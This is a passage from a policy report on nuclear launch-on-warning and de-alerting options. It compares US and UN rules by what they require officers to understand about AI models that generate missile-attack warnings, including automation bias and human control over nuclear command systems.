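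The three-minute limit on the first report would probably remain, since a president who intends to wait still needs early notice to reach safety and get aircraft into the air. But that report would become easier to correct, because radar evidence at minute 15 or a confirmed detonation at minute 27 could still change the decision.

The main argument for the change is that the United States does not have to launch right away. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of U.S. silo-based missiles would probably survive a Russian first strike. They also cite an analysis finding that the United States would have more warheads for each remaining target than before the attack, because many Russian silos would already be empty. Waiting would also make it harder for a terrorist group to provoke a nuclear launch with a false signal.

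The main deterrence argument against giving up early launch is that it could invite an attack. An adversary planning to destroy U.S. missile silos must currently consider that the missiles may leave before its warheads arrive. If the United States gave up launching early, the adversary could count on hitting loaded silos, which would make a strike more attractive. An adversary might also try to kill U.S. leaders before they decided anything. Even a small increase in the risk of a deliberate attack could outweigh a reduction in the risk of a mistaken launch, and nobody has good figures for either.

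This argument is strongest for a country that fears losing its whole force. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) expect that such fears could push more states towards launch on warning.

One compromise would be to keep the ability to launch early while planning not to need it, which is roughly how Chambers and colleagues describe existing US policy. Falcone and colleagues reply that having the option puts pressure on the president, who would face political and strategic consequences for not using it. If they are right, a policy statement alone would change little, and commanders would also have to stop rehearsing to meet the deadline.

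De-alerting goes further by making the weapons slower to launch. India has promoted it at the United Nations through a resolution dating from 1998, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). A country that has de-alerted its missiles can't launch them within a few minutes of a false alarm. But if it puts them back on alert in a crisis, its adversary may conclude that an attack is coming.

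Falcone and colleagues concede that an adversary might exploit the delayed order by faking a convincing attack across several systems, waiting for the president to give the order, and then cutting communications so that nobody could cancel it. They answer that other means of communication would still work, since no real warheads would have landed. That is only partly reassuring, because the order will go ahead if every line fails. A president who waits without giving any order avoids this danger, but the country then needs a surviving leader and a working line before it can retaliate.

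### What the rules require a user to see, ask or know

Existing rules deal mostly with who decides. The table compares the main American and international texts by what they require of the person who uses a model.

| Text | Is it binding? | Does it reach a warning model? | What the user must be able to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Yes, on the department | Probably not, because it covers weapon systems | An interface that trained operators can readily understand |
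| Defense Department AI principles, 2020 | Department policy, not law | Yes, as part of the department's AI | The technology and how it works, for "relevant personnel" |
| Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 | A statement of policy within a law | Not as far as sensor data are concerned | Nothing |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | No | Yes, as military AI in general | What the system can and cannot do |
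| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, 2025 | No | It depends on how a state defines its nuclear command system | Nothing |

Directive 3000.09 comes closest to requiring explanations. The 2023 version calls for an understandable interface and for technology and data that relevant personnel can audit and explain. However, the directive governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. A model that labels an infrared source as a launch doesn't select a target or fire anything, so the directive probably wouldn't apply to the console at Buckley.

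The department's AI principles do apply there. Under the principle of traceability, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and operation, and should be able to audit its data and methods. A commander could cite this to demand a list of known failures. But the department could also satisfy it by training an engineer who is not on shift, and a general understanding of the technology is not enough for an officer to know why it raised a particular alarm. In January 2026 the department adopted what the Federation of American Scientists calls an "AI-First" strategy to speed up military adoption of AI. It is unclear how much weight the department will give the older principle when it slows a project down.

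Section 1638 is law, but it only states a policy. The Federation of American Scientists quotes its requirement of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use, and points out that AI raises problems that a human in the loop doesn't solve. A president who launched because of an unexplained false alarm would have met that requirement. Shaw and colleagues report that the Nuclear Threat Initiative's science advisers also feared that a human in the loop might be "necessary but insufficient" when technology can corrupt the information people rely on.

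Under the Political Declaration, a voluntary set of commitments that the US State Department launched in 2023, endorsing states should train users of military AI to understand its limits and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. According to Shanahan, the original draft also called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. The training commitment would still cover a warning officer, because it applies to military AI in general.

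UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is the most direct international text on the subject. The Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The preamble mentions automation bias and misleading outputs, but the Assembly did not ask that users be able to see the evidence behind an output or find out how the system fails, so a state whose officers confirm every alarm without checking could claim to comply.

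The resolution may not cover the sensors. Su and colleagues explain that the American definition of nuclear command, control and communications includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, whereas in China the term refers mainly to command-and-control software. They add that states have not agreed on what human control means or which actions it must cover. According to the preamble, China and the United States affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", while France and Britain included actions critical to "informing" that decision, which would cover warning.

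The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States and Russia had opposed it in committee, as the title of the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* indicates. Every nuclear weapon state abstained or voted against it, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Such resolutions are generally not legally binding, although they can help establish norms, as Arab News explains in *Three Pakistan-backed UN arms control resolutions pass amid Indian, Israeli opposition*. The governments that run warning systems have therefore accepted no duty under this one.

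The Assembly put the subject back on its agenda for the session that began in September 2026. On 19 October, India told the meeting that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement, as News India Times reports it, does not address what the people who inform that decision should be able to check.

A rule on warning would be easier to enforce if inspectors could check compliance at a console. Congress could require Strategic Command to demonstrate each year that an officer can open a single sensor's report without going through a learned model, and that every crew has recently practised rejecting a false output. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that Congress use reporting requirements for the most sensitive functions. The list of failure conditions would have to stay classified, because an attacker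 could use it to choose when to launch. Congress could inspect the list in secret, but other governments would have to trust American assurances.
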